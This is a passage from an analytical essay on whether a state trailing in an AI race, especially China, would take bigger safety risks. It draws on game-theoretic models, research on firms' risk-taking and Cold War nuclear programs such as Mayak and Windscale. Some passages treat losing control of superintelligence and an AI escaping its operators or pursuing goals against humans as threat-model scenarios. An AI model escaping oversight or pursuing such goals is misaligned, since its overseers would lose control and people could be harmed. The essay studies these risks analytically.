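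Reporting from 2026 mostly supports Alexander's account of Chinese priorities. VandeHei (2026) writes in *Inside China's mind on AI* that officials are concentrating on widespread domestic use of AI that they can monitor and steer. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* also finds Chinese developers competing on kinds of progress outside the frontier race, and attributes this partly to Beijing's policies and partly to constraints on the industry. If a chip shortage is one of those constraints, being held back has so far helped push China away from the frontier race, which would count against the fear that export controls make it reckless. However, Liu (2026) argues in *Xi Jinping has made China’s hard-tech rise core to his policy* that the label "fast follower" is out of date, because China is now also at the frontier, partly as a result of American pressure.

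Even if Alexander is right, a fast follower may still be careless. A country that puts second-best AI in charge of drones and missile targeting may be taking a serious risk, even if it never trains a frontier model. The dangerous laggard in *Safety Not Guaranteed* similarly deploys a weaker version of a technology before understanding it.

Gregory Kulacki of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, thinks China and the United States want different things from AI. *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI* (Kulacki, 2025) relies largely on an unnamed expert from a leading Chinese university, who spoke at a meeting the group co-hosted in Tokyo. According to the expert, hundreds of small and medium-sized Chinese companies are competing to make products that pay off now, especially robots for manufacturing. The big companies are also pursuing artificial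 general intelligence (AGI), usually taken to mean AI that matches people at most cognitive tasks. But AGI does not drive party policy or the investments of most entrepreneurs and local governments. Officials worry about AI disrupting society and have put considerable effort into governing it.

This is one person's account, passed on by an organization that wants the two countries to cooperate. It also leaves a gap in the argument, because an American victory in the race could badly harm China even if China never entered it and only wanted better factories.

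The law professors Yonathan Arbel and Matthew Tokson (2026) give a reason to think losing would do less harm. In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, they argue that the competition has no finish line and that knowledge leaks to whoever is behind. OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024 and said little about how it worked. The release alone showed that the approach could work, and four months later DeepSeek had a reasoning model of its own. If this is typical, falling behind is temporary and does fairly little harm.

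Arbel and Tokson admit that some leads have lasted for decades, including the one in extreme ultraviolet lithography, the chipmaking technology that China cannot buy. So their argument is good when applied to models but much weaker when applied to compute. They also concede that superintelligence could bring enormous strategic advantages, and that a state that thought its rival was about to get a superweapon might strike first.

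### A state that understands the danger

In Alexander's account, China is calm because it doesn't believe in superintelligence, but another argument for calm starts from a state that does. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) finds that the case for an American race to superintelligence requires assuming both that the first state to build it will gain a decisive military advantage and that states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with their own survival.

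They argue that a race would be very dangerous if both assumptions were true. A rival that saw the project coming might attack before it was finished. A system able to overwhelm the armies of great powers would threaten its makers if it escaped their control, and a race would leave them little time to learn how to control it. Even if they did control it, the few people in charge could use it to overthrow their own government. An informed state would therefore prefer that nobody built superintelligence.

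Katzke and Futerman model this as a trust dilemma. Each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both build. If only one builds, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (The paper's table, read in the usual order, swaps the 2 and the 0, but only this version fits its text.) Neither state wants to build if the other holds back, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma each would build whatever the other did. If a state thinks its rival will hold back with probability t, holding back is worth 10t and building is worth 2t + (1 − t). Holding back is better when t is above one ninth, so with these payoffs a state needs to be only about 11% confident that its rival will hold back.

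The paper also gives an example in which a rational state builds superintelligence despite the risk. The United States is about to develop superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. It goes ahead because it sees a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence if the United States holds back, and it considers that outcome as bad as losing control. If a trailing state held back, its rival would be more likely to build superintelligence than China is in this example, but the trailing state's own attempt would also be less likely to succeed first.

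The trust dilemma gives both states the same payoffs, so it can't show how being behind affects a state. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) gives the leader and the laggard different chances, and argues that a moratorium on superintelligence can be in a state's own interest. Two of the paper's seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for superintelligence development to be banned for now.

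In their game, each state chooses once, either to race or to pause. The winner's system is safe if it paused, but if it raced, it loses control of the system 15% of the time, which is a catastrophe for both states. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss is worth 1 − W and a catastrophe is worth −C, so W is the advantage of winning and C is how bad a loss of control would be. Racing against a paused rival improves a state's odds of winning, by a factor of about 4.5 when the states are fairly sure what it takes to win.

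Let P be the leader's chance of winning if both states make the same choice. If the leader pauses, the laggard prefers to pause too when

C > 5.18·W·P − 1

If the laggard pauses, the leader prefers to pause when

C > 5.18·W·(1 − P) − 1

The number 5.18 comes from (1 − 1/4.48)/0.15, so it is smaller if racing helps less or is more dangerous. If the rival races, 19.7 takes its place. The formulas give these thresholds for C when W is 1, meaning that the winner takes everything:

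| Leader's chance of winning (P) | Leader pauses if laggard pauses | Laggard pauses if leader pauses | Leader pauses even if laggard races | Laggard pauses even if leader races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.6 | 1.6 | 8.9 | 8.9 |
| 73% | 0.4 | 2.8 | 4.3 | 13.4 |
| 88% | Always | 3.6 | 1.4 | 16.4 |

As the gap widens, the laggard must fear catastrophe more before it will pause, while the leader will pause with less fear. A laggard with a 12% chance of winning can raise it to 38% by racing against a paused leader. It will pause too only if it thinks a loss of control would be at least 3.6 times as bad as a safe win would be good. The paper argues for a moratorium, but its laggard behaves much like the one in the view that any actor who falls behind takes more risk.

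In this model, a wide gap can also let both states pause without having to trust each other. In an even race, if C is between 1.6 and 8.9, both states would like a joint pause, but each will race if it expects the other to. At 88%, if C is above 3.6, the leader pauses whatever the laggard does, and the laggard then pauses too. If C is between 1.4 and 3.6, however, the leader pauses and the laggard races, an outcome that Roussel and colleagues call Subversion.

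These results assume a rational laggard that considers a loss of control as bad as the leader does. The paper treats C as an objective fact and leaves differing beliefs about it to future work. The formulas hold without this assumption, because each state's thresholds depend only on its own C, but the joint pause may not. If P is 88% and both states put C at 4, both pause. If the laggard puts C at only 2, because it doubts the danger or expects to escape the worst of it, it races while the leader keeps pausing. The leader cannot restore the joint pause by putting its own C higher.

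The paper's hopeful conclusion depends on how the trailing state sees the danger, and the paper has little evidence about that. Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived harm of losing control is rising, but they rely mostly on Western open letters, American opinion polls and the safety institutes that Britain, the United States and their partners have set up, none of which shows what the Chinese leadership thinks.

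A reckless laggard is also less likely to cause a catastrophe the further behind it is, because in this game only the winner's choice can cause one. If the leader has an 88% chance of winning, a laggard that races while the leader pauses causes a catastrophe about 6% of the time. If the leader's chance is 98%, that falls to about 1%. This is reassuring only if weaker systems are harmless, which Fudenberg and Koh also assume about AI behind the frontier.

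The two arguments that a trailing state would stay calm don't strengthen each other, because they require it to hold opposite beliefs. In Alexander's account, China is relaxed because it doubts that superintelligence will come, whereas the states in *The Manhattan Trap* hold back because they take superintelligence very seriously. A government between these two positions is more worrying. If it came to believe that AI will decide the contest but not that AI could escape control, it would have a strong reason to race and only a weak reason to be careful.

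Chinese beliefs seem to be changing. In *Trump on superintelligence*, the blogger jacquesthibs (2026) reports that in November 2026 the party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that AI could develop goals at odds with what people expect and threaten human survival. The article did not call for slowing down, and some readers may take it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy. In the same period, Chinese lab leaders were talking openly about recursive self-improvement, and the company Zhipu said it wanted its next model to train itself entirely. The blogger has the impression that Chinese companies increasingly expect AGI but not superintelligence. If so, the companies are close to the worrying case, while at least one official journal has begun to take the danger seriously.

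### A state that would rather gamble than lose

People who expect a trailing state to be bolder also start from a difference between states and companies. A government can stop companies from competing to be the least careful, but no government stands above the United States and China. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that regulation is much harder to achieve between sovereign states. They describe three dangers of a race to superintelligence: a country that races could lose, it could start a war, or humanity could lose control of the AI.

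Proponents of this view quote Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) on the danger of losing control. *Superintelligence Strategy* recalls the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", which implied that defeat by the communists would be worse than the risk of nuclear war. The three argue that similar reasoning in an AI race could lead officials to accept a 10% or greater chance of losing control if they thought the alternative was to fall behind a rival. They contrast this with the limit set by the physicist Arthur Compton when Manhattan Project scientists worried that the first atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. Compton put the highest acceptable risk at three in a million, and a 10% risk is more than 30,000 times as large.

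If officials see defeat as being as bad as catastrophe, it follows easily that they would accept a 10% risk of disaster. This makes e equal to 1 in the inequality from the simplified race. Suppose the trailing state has no other way to catch up, its leaders bear the full harm of a disaster, and a gamble fails harmlessly half the time. The state then gambles at any risk of disaster below 50%. If it has an even chance of catching up by other means, it still gambles at any risk below 25%. So the claim that needs defending is that officials would see defeat this way. A slogan is weak evidence for it, since people can repeat one without ever having to act on it.

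Katzke and Futerman also equate being at a rival's mercy with catastrophe, yet they conclude that states should hold back. They differ from Hendrycks and his co-authors mainly over whether rivals could trust each other enough to do so. Hendrycks and his co-authors think a voluntary moratorium would fail because armies want the capabilities it would forbid and neither side could check that the other was complying. Katzke and Futerman think a prohibited project would be hard to hide because of its size, and that imperfect checks would be enough because both sides have so much to lose.

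The slogan applies to leading states as much as to trailing ones, since a country that is ahead can be just as afraid of losing. The United States is in front, yet Arbel and Tokson quote its defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, as saying of military AI that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Leading companies face the same pressure.

Rendall and colleagues suggest that handing nuclear launch decisions to a machine might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground, and they cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent. AI companies have never faced a choice like this. If the suggestion is right, the companies' record could understate what a trailing state would risk.

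Yet the same authors don't think that China is racing now. They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, and they suspect that American companies have exaggerated the threat. They add that China might feel compelled to race if Americans keep insisting that a race is on. This is close to Krishnan's reply to Alexander. A trailing China could be calm today and act boldly later, without falling any further behind.

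### Where the views part

Most of these disagreements are about the value of one term or another in the inequality, which says that a trailing actor gambles when

(1 − s)·e·(1 − σ) > δ·L

The variable e represents how bad it is to lose. Krishnan describes two possibilities. If AI remains an ordinary technology, the country that loses ends up like Europe, which he thinks is not so bad. If AI becomes godlike, the loss is permanent. A losing company can go bankrupt, which hardly ever happens to a great power, but it isn't obvious whether that makes defeat less bad for a state or leaves it with more to protect.

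L, the share of a disaster that the decision-maker feels, depends on who decides and who is harmed. Katzke and Futerman describe a state that counts a threat to humanity as a threat to itself, so its L is close to 1. In practice, the decision-maker could be a party leader, a general or the founder of a lab, and each might expect to bear a different share of the harm.

A trailing state's chance of catching up without the gamble, s, depends on its **other options**. It may be able to copy the leader, build its own chip industry or negotiate, and it can also turn to theft or sabotage. Companies have some of these options too, though usually on a smaller scale. These options also take time, and Alexander doesn't expect China to compete seriously on compute until about 2035.

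Finally, **how the state treats its labs** affects δ, the chance that a gamble ends in disaster. A government can make every lab test its systems before release, or hurry them all along. It can also forbid a gamble that a lab would have taken. Unlike a company, which can slow only itself, a government can slow all its domestic labs at once, provided it still wants to when a foreign rival is ahead.

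## Whether having no bankruptcy makes a state calmer or bolder

The most common objection to using companies as a guide to states is that a great power cannot go bankrupt. A lab that falls too far behind may lose its customers and investors and have to close, whereas China would still exist after losing an AI race. A trailing state should therefore feel less pressure than a trailing company and have less reason to gamble.

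This objection depends on the threat of bankruptcy making companies reckless, but there is evidence that it can make them either reckless or careful. Owners who are about to lose everything can gamble at other people's expense. But a company that could be ruined by one more mistake might also become very careful, in which case an actor that can't go bankrupt would be bolder.

The trailing American companies were not close to bankruptcy either. Google's parent company, Alphabet, made a profit of about $60 billion in the year before Bard's release, and Meta and xAI could afford huge data centers. These companies probably didn't hurry out of fear of closing, so a state's freedom from bankruptcy sets it apart from them less than the objection implies.

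### Owners with nothing left to lose

Limited liability means a company's owners can lose no more than they invested. Suppose a company is worth $10 billion and one of its AI systems does $100 billion of damage. The owners lose $10 billion, and other people bear the remaining $90 billion. The owners' share of the disaster is therefore 0.1, which is the value of L in the inequality for when a trailing actor gambles, (1 − s)·e·(1 − σ) > δ·L.

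If losing the race would also bankrupt the company, defeat costs the owners $10 billion too. The loss from defeat, e, is measured against the whole disaster, so it is also 0.1. The two cancel out, which leaves

(1 − s)·(1 − σ) > δ

If the company has no other way to survive (s = 0), this is true whenever the gamble has any chance of success, because the owners lose everything if they wait and can't lose more than that if they gamble.

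A company that would keep half its value after losing the race has more reason to be careful. Its e is 0.05. If half of its gambles would fail harmlessly, it gambles only when the risk of disaster is below 25%. A state with the values from the earlier example (e = 0.3 and L = 1) gambles only when that risk is below 15%. These numbers are invented, but they show why someone might expect a state to be calmer.

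Limited liability limits only financial losses. A chief executive might still go to prison after a disaster, and limited liability is no protection against a catastrophe that kills everyone. It should matter most for accidents large enough to bankrupt a company but far smaller than a global catastrophe, such as a major cyberattack by an AI system that has escaped its operators' control.

Akey and Appel (2020), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, studied how the rule affects industrial pollution. They used United States v. Bestfoods, a US Supreme Court decision about who pays to clean up a toxic site when the subsidiary responsible for it is insolvent. Before the decision, courts in some parts of the country could make a parent company pay if it controlled the subsidiary or was merely able to. The Supreme Court limited this to parents that had directly operated the polluting plant. Courts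 elsewhere already used a narrow test, so plants in those areas served as a comparison group.

Over the next five years, the plants whose parents had gained protection increased their toxic ground pollution by about 5–9% relative to the comparison group. They didn't measurably increase production, but they cut back by 15–17% on changes to their production processes that prevent pollution. The extra pollution came mostly from less solvent subsidiaries, and from plants whose parents were near financial distress or already had environmental liabilities. Akey and Appel suggest that such companies may skip prevention to free up money for more urgent needs.

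Pollution is a better comparison for AI safety than most corporate gambles, because much of the harm falls on outsiders. The study therefore gives some support to the idea that financial trouble makes companies less careful with other people's safety. But the effect is modest, and Akey and Appel acknowledge that several other studies found no sign of distressed companies shifting risk onto others.

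### What companies do when they miss their targets

According to the behavioral theory of the firm, the usual starting point for management researchers, managers compare their results with a target based on the company's past results or its rivals'. If they fall short, they look for ways to improve and become more willing to take risks. A lab that releases a chatbot early because a rival has a better one would fit this theory.

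Staw, Sandelands and Dutton (1981), in *Threat Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior*, proposed that when an organization faces a serious threat, its people take in less information and control moves to fewer people nearer the top. The organization then falls back on whatever it is most used to doing. They based this hypothesis, known as threat rigidity, on a review of earlier research and had no new data. It became popular, but DeBode, Mazzei and colleagues (2025), in *Old Habits Die Hard*, conclude that researchers have done little to develop it and have often strayed from its core arguments. Rigidity is also different from caution, since a lab used to releasing products quickly may respond to a threat by continuing to do so.

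James March and Zur Shapira reconciled the two predictions in 1992 by arguing that decision-makers have two reference points, a target and a survival point, and attend to only one at a time. Managers focused on the target take more risk as they fall further below it, while managers focused on survival take less risk as their resources run out. Two companies with the same poor results may therefore behave in opposite ways if their managers are focused on different points.

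Audia and Greve (2006), in *Less Likely to Fail*, added that managers focus on whichever is nearer, their target or the survival point, and that large resources push the survival point further away. Suppose two companies both have a target of 100 and a result of 88. The weaker company would fail at 80, so it is closer to failure than to its target and becomes cautious. The stronger one would fail only at 20, so it focuses on reaching its target and takes more risk.

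They tested this on 11 Japanese shipbuilders from 1974 to 1995, using 178 yearly observations. The risky decision was whether to expand a factory. Demand for ships fluctuates a great deal, and a shipbuilder that expands at the wrong time can't easily get rid of its specialized machinery. The companies ranged in size from fewer than 600 employees to 78,104 at Mitsubishi.

When profits fell below a company's own recent record, small companies cut back on expansion and large ones invested more. In one analysis, which measured profit as return on equity, an extra shortfall of 10 percentage points was associated with about 7% less machinery at year-end for the smallest company and about 31% more for the largest. The estimated response switches from cutting back to investing more at about 1,600 employees, or at about 6,600 on a broader measure of expansion that also includes other fixed assets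 and the number of workers.

The evidence is stronger for the small companies than for the large ones. When Audia and Greve measured profit as return on assets instead, the largest company's response on the broader measure was not statistically significant. Large companies also expanded less than small ones overall, which Audia and Greve attribute to slow decision-making.

A great power has far more resources than Mitsubishi. If its leaders behave like the managers of large shipbuilders, they will rarely think about the state's survival, and falling behind will make them bolder. In that case, the lack of bankruptcy is a reason to worry more about a trailing China.

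However, falling behind rivals made no measurable difference to the shipbuilders' expansion, while falling short of their own past performance did. Audia and Greve suggest that the managers saw their companies as too different from other shipbuilders to compare, and they cite earlier research showing that radio stations, which are more alike, respond strongly to rivals' results. AI labs compare their models on the same tests, so they are probably more like radio stations. A state could behave like either the shipbuilders or the radio stations. Chinese AI has improved enormously compared with its own past, and falls short only when compared with American AI or with the Chinese government's 2017 goal of leading the world by 2030.

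*Variable risk preferences in new firm growth and survival* (Wennberg, Delmar and McKelvie, 2016) followed 14,760 Swedish start-ups in professional services for up to eight years. Most began with fewer than two employees. When a start-up's survival was threatened, its owners were more likely to try to grow out of trouble than to close, but owners of larger start-ups were less likely to try growing. That is almost the reverse of the pattern in shipbuilding, perhaps partly because a small consultancy can grow by hiring one more person, while a shipbuilder has to commit a lot of money to equipment.

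*Motivation and Ability* (Ref, Hu and colleagues, 2024) draws on experiments and company data to argue that as a company falls further below its target, it tends to become more willing to take risks but less able to. Companies therefore take the most risk when they are moderately behind. A state can tax and borrow, so it should be able to keep taking risks for longer than a company. But money can't relieve a shortage of compute if nobody will sell the chips, and a severe shortage could limit China's ability to take risks even if its leaders became more willing.

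The wider research doesn't settle the matter. *Understanding heterogeneity in the performance feedback-response relationship* (Verver, van Zelst and colleagues, 2018) combined 259 results from 154 studies and found that responses to good and bad performance depend heavily on context. It found stronger evidence that organizations search for solutions than that they change what they do. *Organizational responses to performance feedback* (2021) reviews 113 studies and also describes the findings as varied and sometimes contradictory.

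Some of the conflict disappears if we separate risks that cost money, such as expanding a shipyard, from risks that save it, such as neglecting pollution controls. A company near failure may avoid the first kind, as the small shipbuilders did, and take the second, as the distressed polluters did. Skipping safety tests is more like neglecting pollution controls, because it saves time, staff and compute. So evidence that companies near failure invest less is no reason to expect a struggling AI lab to be careful. Likewise, the behavior of large shipbuilders is a better guide to whether China would fund an ambitious chip project than to whether it would let its labs skip safety tests.

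### How rarely states die

According to the political scientist Tanisha Fazal's book *State Death* (2007), about half the countries on a map of the world in 1816 have since disappeared. Buffer states, which lie between two rivals, were especially vulnerable. But state death has become rare since 1945, and a large country with nuclear weapons is unlikely to be conquered.

The lack of bankruptcy among states weakens the comparison between international politics and a market. Part of Waltz's argument was that competition removes actors that behave badly, so the survivors tend to behave sensibly even if nobody planned it. *Realism, reckless states, and natural selection* (Rendall 2022) discusses the objection that this can't work well if states hardly ever die. Sweden, Spain, Portugal and the Netherlands all dropped out of the competition among great powers but survived. The states that died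 mostly did so in waves, around the Franco-Prussian War and the two world wars. Geography often mattered more than skill. Germany invaded Belgium and Norway but not Switzerland or Sweden, and it is hard to believe that the Swiss and Swedes were spared because their foreign policies were much better.

The market comparison has a similar problem even for companies. Rendall quotes the economist Edith Penrose, who objected in 1952 that real firms don't compete intensely enough for only the best adapted to survive.

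If competition rarely destroys states, it can't be relied on to eliminate reckless ones, since a state can suffer badly for a mistake and survive to repeat it. In *Reckless States and Realism*, Mearsheimer (2009) argues that even Waltz expected great powers to behave recklessly quite often and to suffer for it.

Rendall thinks the more important contest is over rank. States can survive easily but find it hard to remain great powers, and those that do remain great powers tend to behave as if they were maximizing their influence, even when this makes them less secure. International competition therefore favors states with expansionist institutions and ideologies. Democracy counteracts this because voters value security, so Rendall expects authoritarian great powers to be more prone to dangerous gambles.

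On this account, China might care a great deal about falling behind even if its survival were never in doubt, so e in the inequality could be high without any threat of conquest. But Rendall's main examples are Napoleonic France, Nazi Germany and Putin's Russia, all of which started wars. They are evidence about whether a state might provoke a conflict, but they provide little evidence about whether it would test its AI models properly. France and Germany also lost their bids to dominate Europe, so their history gives little reason to think such gambles succeed.

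A state can collapse without being conquered. The Soviet Union broke up in 1991 without a foreign invasion, even though it had thousands of nuclear weapons. Chinese leaders have good reason to worry about a collapse from within, but being months behind in AI is much less serious than the economic and political troubles that brought down the Soviet Union. They would have more to fear if they thought American AI could disable China's nuclear forces. They might then focus on survival instead of catching up. The threat rigidity hypothesis predicts that they would centralize control and rely on familiar methods, which might mean stricter supervision of the labs, a crash program, or both.

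### Leaders who can lose office

A leader can lose office, and sometimes life, while the state survives. In 1994, the political scientists George Downs and David Rocke used this difference to explain why leaders keep fighting wars they are losing, a behavior they called "gambling for resurrection." Voters often can't tell whether a war was a good idea, so they judge the leader by its result. The threat of dismissal discourages leaders from starting foolish wars, but encourages them to continue a war that is going badly.

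Suppose, with invented numbers, that a settlement now would do the country 10 units of harm and remove its leader from office. Fighting on would bring a 20% chance of winning with no further harm and an 80% chance of a worse defeat that does 50 units of harm. That averages 40 units, so the country should settle. The leader will fight on, because a settlement means certain removal and fighting gives a one in five chance of staying in power. As with limited liability, the person deciding has nothing more to lose, and other people bear the harm from a larger disaster.

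Hein Goemans argued in *War and Punishment* (2000) that a leader's temptation to gamble when losing a war depends on the type of regime. A democratic leader who loses a war usually loses office but rarely suffers anything worse. A highly repressive ruler can often survive a moderate defeat by suppressing opponents. The temptation is greatest for leaders of regimes in between, who can't rely on repression and may face exile, prison or death even after a moderate defeat.

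Being behind in AI probably does not currently threaten a Chinese leader in this way. China has trailed the United States in advanced chips for decades, and no Chinese leader has lost power because of it. Most citizens would not notice a lag of six to nine months in AI models. The Communist Party controls much of what they read, and they cannot vote its leader out in a national election. By Goemans's reasoning, a strongly repressive government should survive a setback of this size.

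Xi Jinping is more exposed than his predecessors because he has made China's technological rise central to his policy. But a secure leader also has something to lose from an AI disaster, particularly one in China, which gives him a reason not to gamble. To gamble on AI for political rescue, Xi would have to be in serious trouble and believe that a hasty deployment could get him out of it. The most plausible case is a war over Taiwan that was going badly. Even then, the danger would come mainly from losing the war, and a China with better chips might face the same temptation.

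### Chinese labs can still fail

Chinese labs are companies and can fail. Two of them, Zhipu and MiniMax, listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. Zhipu's prospectus reported a loss of nearly 3 billion yuan for 2024 on revenue of about 312 million yuan. The listing raised money, but it also gave Zhipu public shareholders, who may become impatient if its models fall behind.

Other labs have more protection from bankruptcy. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance can pay for AI research out of large existing businesses. DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a hedge fund co-founded by Liang Wenfeng, so it had time to do research before it had many paying customers. 01.AI, a start-up founded by the investor Kai-Fu Lee, fell behind, and in 2025 it largely gave up training its own frontier models and began selling products based on DeepSeek's. People who argue that trailing companies become reckless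 tend to overlook those that leave the race instead.

How much a lab fears failure also depends on whether it expects the government to rescue it. The Hungarian economist János Kornai noticed that state-owned firms in socialist economies could lose money for years and stay open because the government gave them subsidies, tax relief or easy credit. Managers came to expect this help, and Kornai called the expectation a soft budget constraint. A firm with a soft budget constraint pays less attention to costs and wants to invest as much as it can, because it expects the government to cover its losses.

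A state-backed lab with a soft budget constraint should therefore be more willing to start expensive projects that may fail. The effect on safety is harder to predict. The lab has less need to rush out a product to pay its bills, and it can more easily afford testing. But its managers need to please officials, so they will hurry if officials reward speed and take care if officials punish accidents. A government that covers a lab's losses may still jail the manager responsible for a disaster.

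Chinese technology companies can't be certain that the state will rescue them. The chipmaker Tsinghua Unigroup had close ties to the state, but it defaulted on its bonds in 2020 and went through a court-led restructuring. Wuhan Hongxin, a chip project with local government backing, collapsed soon afterwards without reaching commercial production. Investment funds belonging to several Chinese cities bought shares in the AI lab Zhipu in 2025, but that doesn't commit the cities to keeping it open.

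A high carry-over weight therefore makes more sense for the labs than for the government. A small Chinese lab that ran short of money and expected no rescue would be worse off than Google was when it released Bard. It would be more like the companies that cut back on pollution controls.

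## Who decides and who is harmed when a state is behind: evidence from past technology races

In the inequality for when a trailing actor gambles, L is the share of a disaster that the decision-maker expects to feel. That person is usually a founder or chief executive in a company. In a state, a national leader may decide to build a weapon, but lower-ranking officials and officers mostly decide how carefully to test it and what to do with the waste. They answer to superiors rather than customers, and they often work in secret.

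### What restrains a company and what restrains a ministry

A company that hurts people can lose customers and investors, and courts can make it pay damages and hand over its records. Lawsuits in the 1970s uncovered letters showing that American asbestos makers had known since the 1930s about the danger to workers' lungs. Employees can object, resign or talk to reporters. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, mentions staff at Anthropic and OpenAI who reportedly think that unreleased models are becoming too powerful to launch safely.

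None of these checks on companies is reliable. Asbestos makers hid the dangers of their product for about forty years, and customers have little reason to punish a company for harming someone else. But a company usually can't forbid a court or a newspaper to investigate.

A security bureaucracy (the armed forces, the intelligence services and the ministries that supply them) can often ignore the people it harms. Its officials depend mainly on superiors, who control their promotion and, in some regimes, their freedom. Rival agencies compete for the same money and the same leader's attention, so they have a motive to expose each other's failures, but exposing a missed deadline probably damages a rival more than showing that it made villagers sick. Secrecy prevents scrutiny by nearly everyone else. *Shooting the Suns* (Bequelin, 2026) argues that in China, controls on the media, universities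 and organizing also leave little in society to push back against the state.

The political scientist Kent Weaver argued in 1986 that politicians try harder to avoid blame than to earn credit, because voters notice losses more than gains. An official with a frightening boss has even more reason to avoid blame. If a test fails, the boss will want to know whose idea the design was, and the official will have an answer only if they copied a design that already worked.

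A small calculation shows how secrecy changes an official's choice. Suppose, with invented numbers, that missing a deadline costs an official 100 units and that taking the blame for poisoning a river costs 50. Treating the waste properly raises the chance of missing the deadline from 10% to 20%, but it lowers the chance of poisoning the river from 50% to 5%. Let k be the chance that the harm comes to the attention of someone who would punish the official for it. The official's expected costs are then:

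- with treatment, 0.2 × 100 + k × 0.05 × 50 = 20 + 2.5k
- without treatment, 0.1 × 100 + k × 0.5 × 50 = 10 + 25k

If the harm is certain to come out (k = 1), the official expects to lose 22.5 with treatment and 35 without it, and so treats the waste. At k = 0.1, the expected losses are 20.25 with treatment and 12.5 without it, so the official releases the waste into the river untreated. The official switches between the two choices at a k of about 0.44, although k does not affect how dangerous the waste is to the villagers. Copying a proven design, however, appeals to the official no matter how secret the project is, because it makes failure less likely and usually saves time.

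So there is some reason to expect a trailing state's officials to work hard at making the project succeed but take little care to avoid hurting people. Four Cold War weapons programs provide a rough test of this.

### The first Soviet bomb

On 20 August 1945, two weeks after the United States bombed Hiroshima, Stalin put Lavrentiy Beria, the head of his secret police, in charge of a committee to build a Soviet atomic bomb. David Holloway describes what followed in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994). That November, the physicist Pyotr Kapitsa wrote to Stalin to complain that the project was imitating the Americans instead of looking for a cheaper path of its own. Kapitsa was off the committee by the end of the year. In January 1946, Stalin told Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific director, to work on a large scale and not to bother looking for the cheapest method.

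Soviet spies had obtained a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb. Soviet physicists were also working on a better design of their own, but they tested a copy of the American bomb first, on 29 August 1949. It yielded 22 kilotons, and their own lighter bomb yielded 38 kilotons two years later. In *The Khariton Version* (1993), an article with Yuri Smirnov, chief designer Yuli Khariton explained that he thought trying anything else would have been irresponsible when relations with the United States were so tense and so much depended on the first test. His account is about as direct as evidence gets that being behind, together with a fear of failure, led a state to choose the cautious design. Holloway retells a story, which he says may not be true, that Beria gave the highest medals after the test to the people he would have shot if it had failed.

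The managers of the same project were careless with people's safety. Its plutonium came from a plant in the southern Urals, now known as Mayak. The plant's first reactor started up in June 1948, and workers extracted the first weapons-grade plutonium in February 1949, according to *Electron paramagnetic resonance measurements of absorbed dose in teeth*, a study of the nearby town. *Mortality of populations potentially exposed to ionising radiation, 1953–2010* reports that in the early years, Mayak's workers received average external doses of around 200 milligray a year or more, about ten times the usual limit for nuclear workers today. Workers had no respirators to keep out plutonium dust until 1958. The plant monitored their exposure from the start, so its managers must have known at least something about the risk.

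A shortage can lead to harm, as it did at a Soviet reactor in January 1949. Corrosion had forced the operators to shut the reactor down. According to Zhores Medvedev in *The Unknown Stalin* (2003), they could have emptied it safely and lost much of the uranium, or had people pull the irradiated pieces out through the top for reuse. The Soviet Union had very little uranium, so they chose the second option. Kurchatov joined in and received a heavy dose of radiation himself.

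Between 1949 and 1956, Mayak also poured radioactive waste into the Techa River. Nearly 30,000 people lived in villages along its banks, and many drank the water. Officials later moved about 7,500 people away without telling them why. Most of the waste went into the river in 1950 and 1951, after the first test had succeeded, so the rush to build the first bomb can't account for it. The Soviet Union was still far behind, with about five bombs in 1950 to America's 300. But the evidence that being behind drove the dumping is more circumstantial than Khariton's explanation of the design.

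### Windscale

Britain had helped to build the American bomb, but in 1946 Congress passed the McMahon Act, which stopped the United States from sharing nuclear secrets. An official later recalled hearing the foreign secretary, Ernest Bevin, tell a cabinet committee that October that Britain needed a bomb with "the bloody Union Jack" on top of it. The government built two reactors at Windscale, on the northwest coast of England, to make plutonium. The first started up in 1950.

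The American reactors at Hanford, in Washington State, used river water for cooling. British engineers worried that a reactor of that type could run out of control if the water failed, and they couldn't find a remote enough site in Britain. They chose an air-cooled reactor instead, which was also quicker to build. Public safety was therefore one of Britain's reasons for departing from a proven design. The physicist John Cockcroft also insisted on filters at the top of the chimneys, which colleagues thought a waste of money.

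The danger came from the graphite in the reactor core. Neutrons knock the atoms in graphite out of place, which stores energy that can come out suddenly as heat. Windscale's operators periodically released this energy by deliberately warming the reactor. They had gradually made these releases less frequent, which kept the reactor producing for longer. During a release in October 1957, they heated the core a second time, and on 10 October they found fuel on fire. They put it out with water the next day, unsure whether the water would cause an explosion. Radioactive iodine drifted over the countryside, and the government banned the sale of milk from about 500 square kilometers for several weeks. Estimates of the resulting cancers go up to about 240, spread over decades. Cockcroft's filters probably prevented many more.

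Lorna Arnold, the historian of Britain's nuclear program, shows in *Windscale 1957* (1992) that the government pushed the site hard. Ministers wanted a hydrogen bomb before an international ban on testing could stop them, and they hoped it would persuade the Americans to share their secrets again. The site had too few staff, and its engineers altered the fuel and loaded other materials into the reactor to get more out of it. Sir William Penney, who ran the official inquiry, found that the operators had applied the second heating too soon and too quickly, with too few instruments and no proper manual for the procedure. Penney was also in charge of designing the British bomb, so he was not an outsider. Organizations that aren't racing anyone can also fail to provide a manual.

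Britain's position had a clearer effect on what happened afterwards. Prime Minister Harold Macmillan published a milder summary of Penney's report and kept the full version secret. It was not made public until 1988. He wrote in his diary that releasing it might endanger a deal with the US Congress on nuclear cooperation, which Britain got in 1958.

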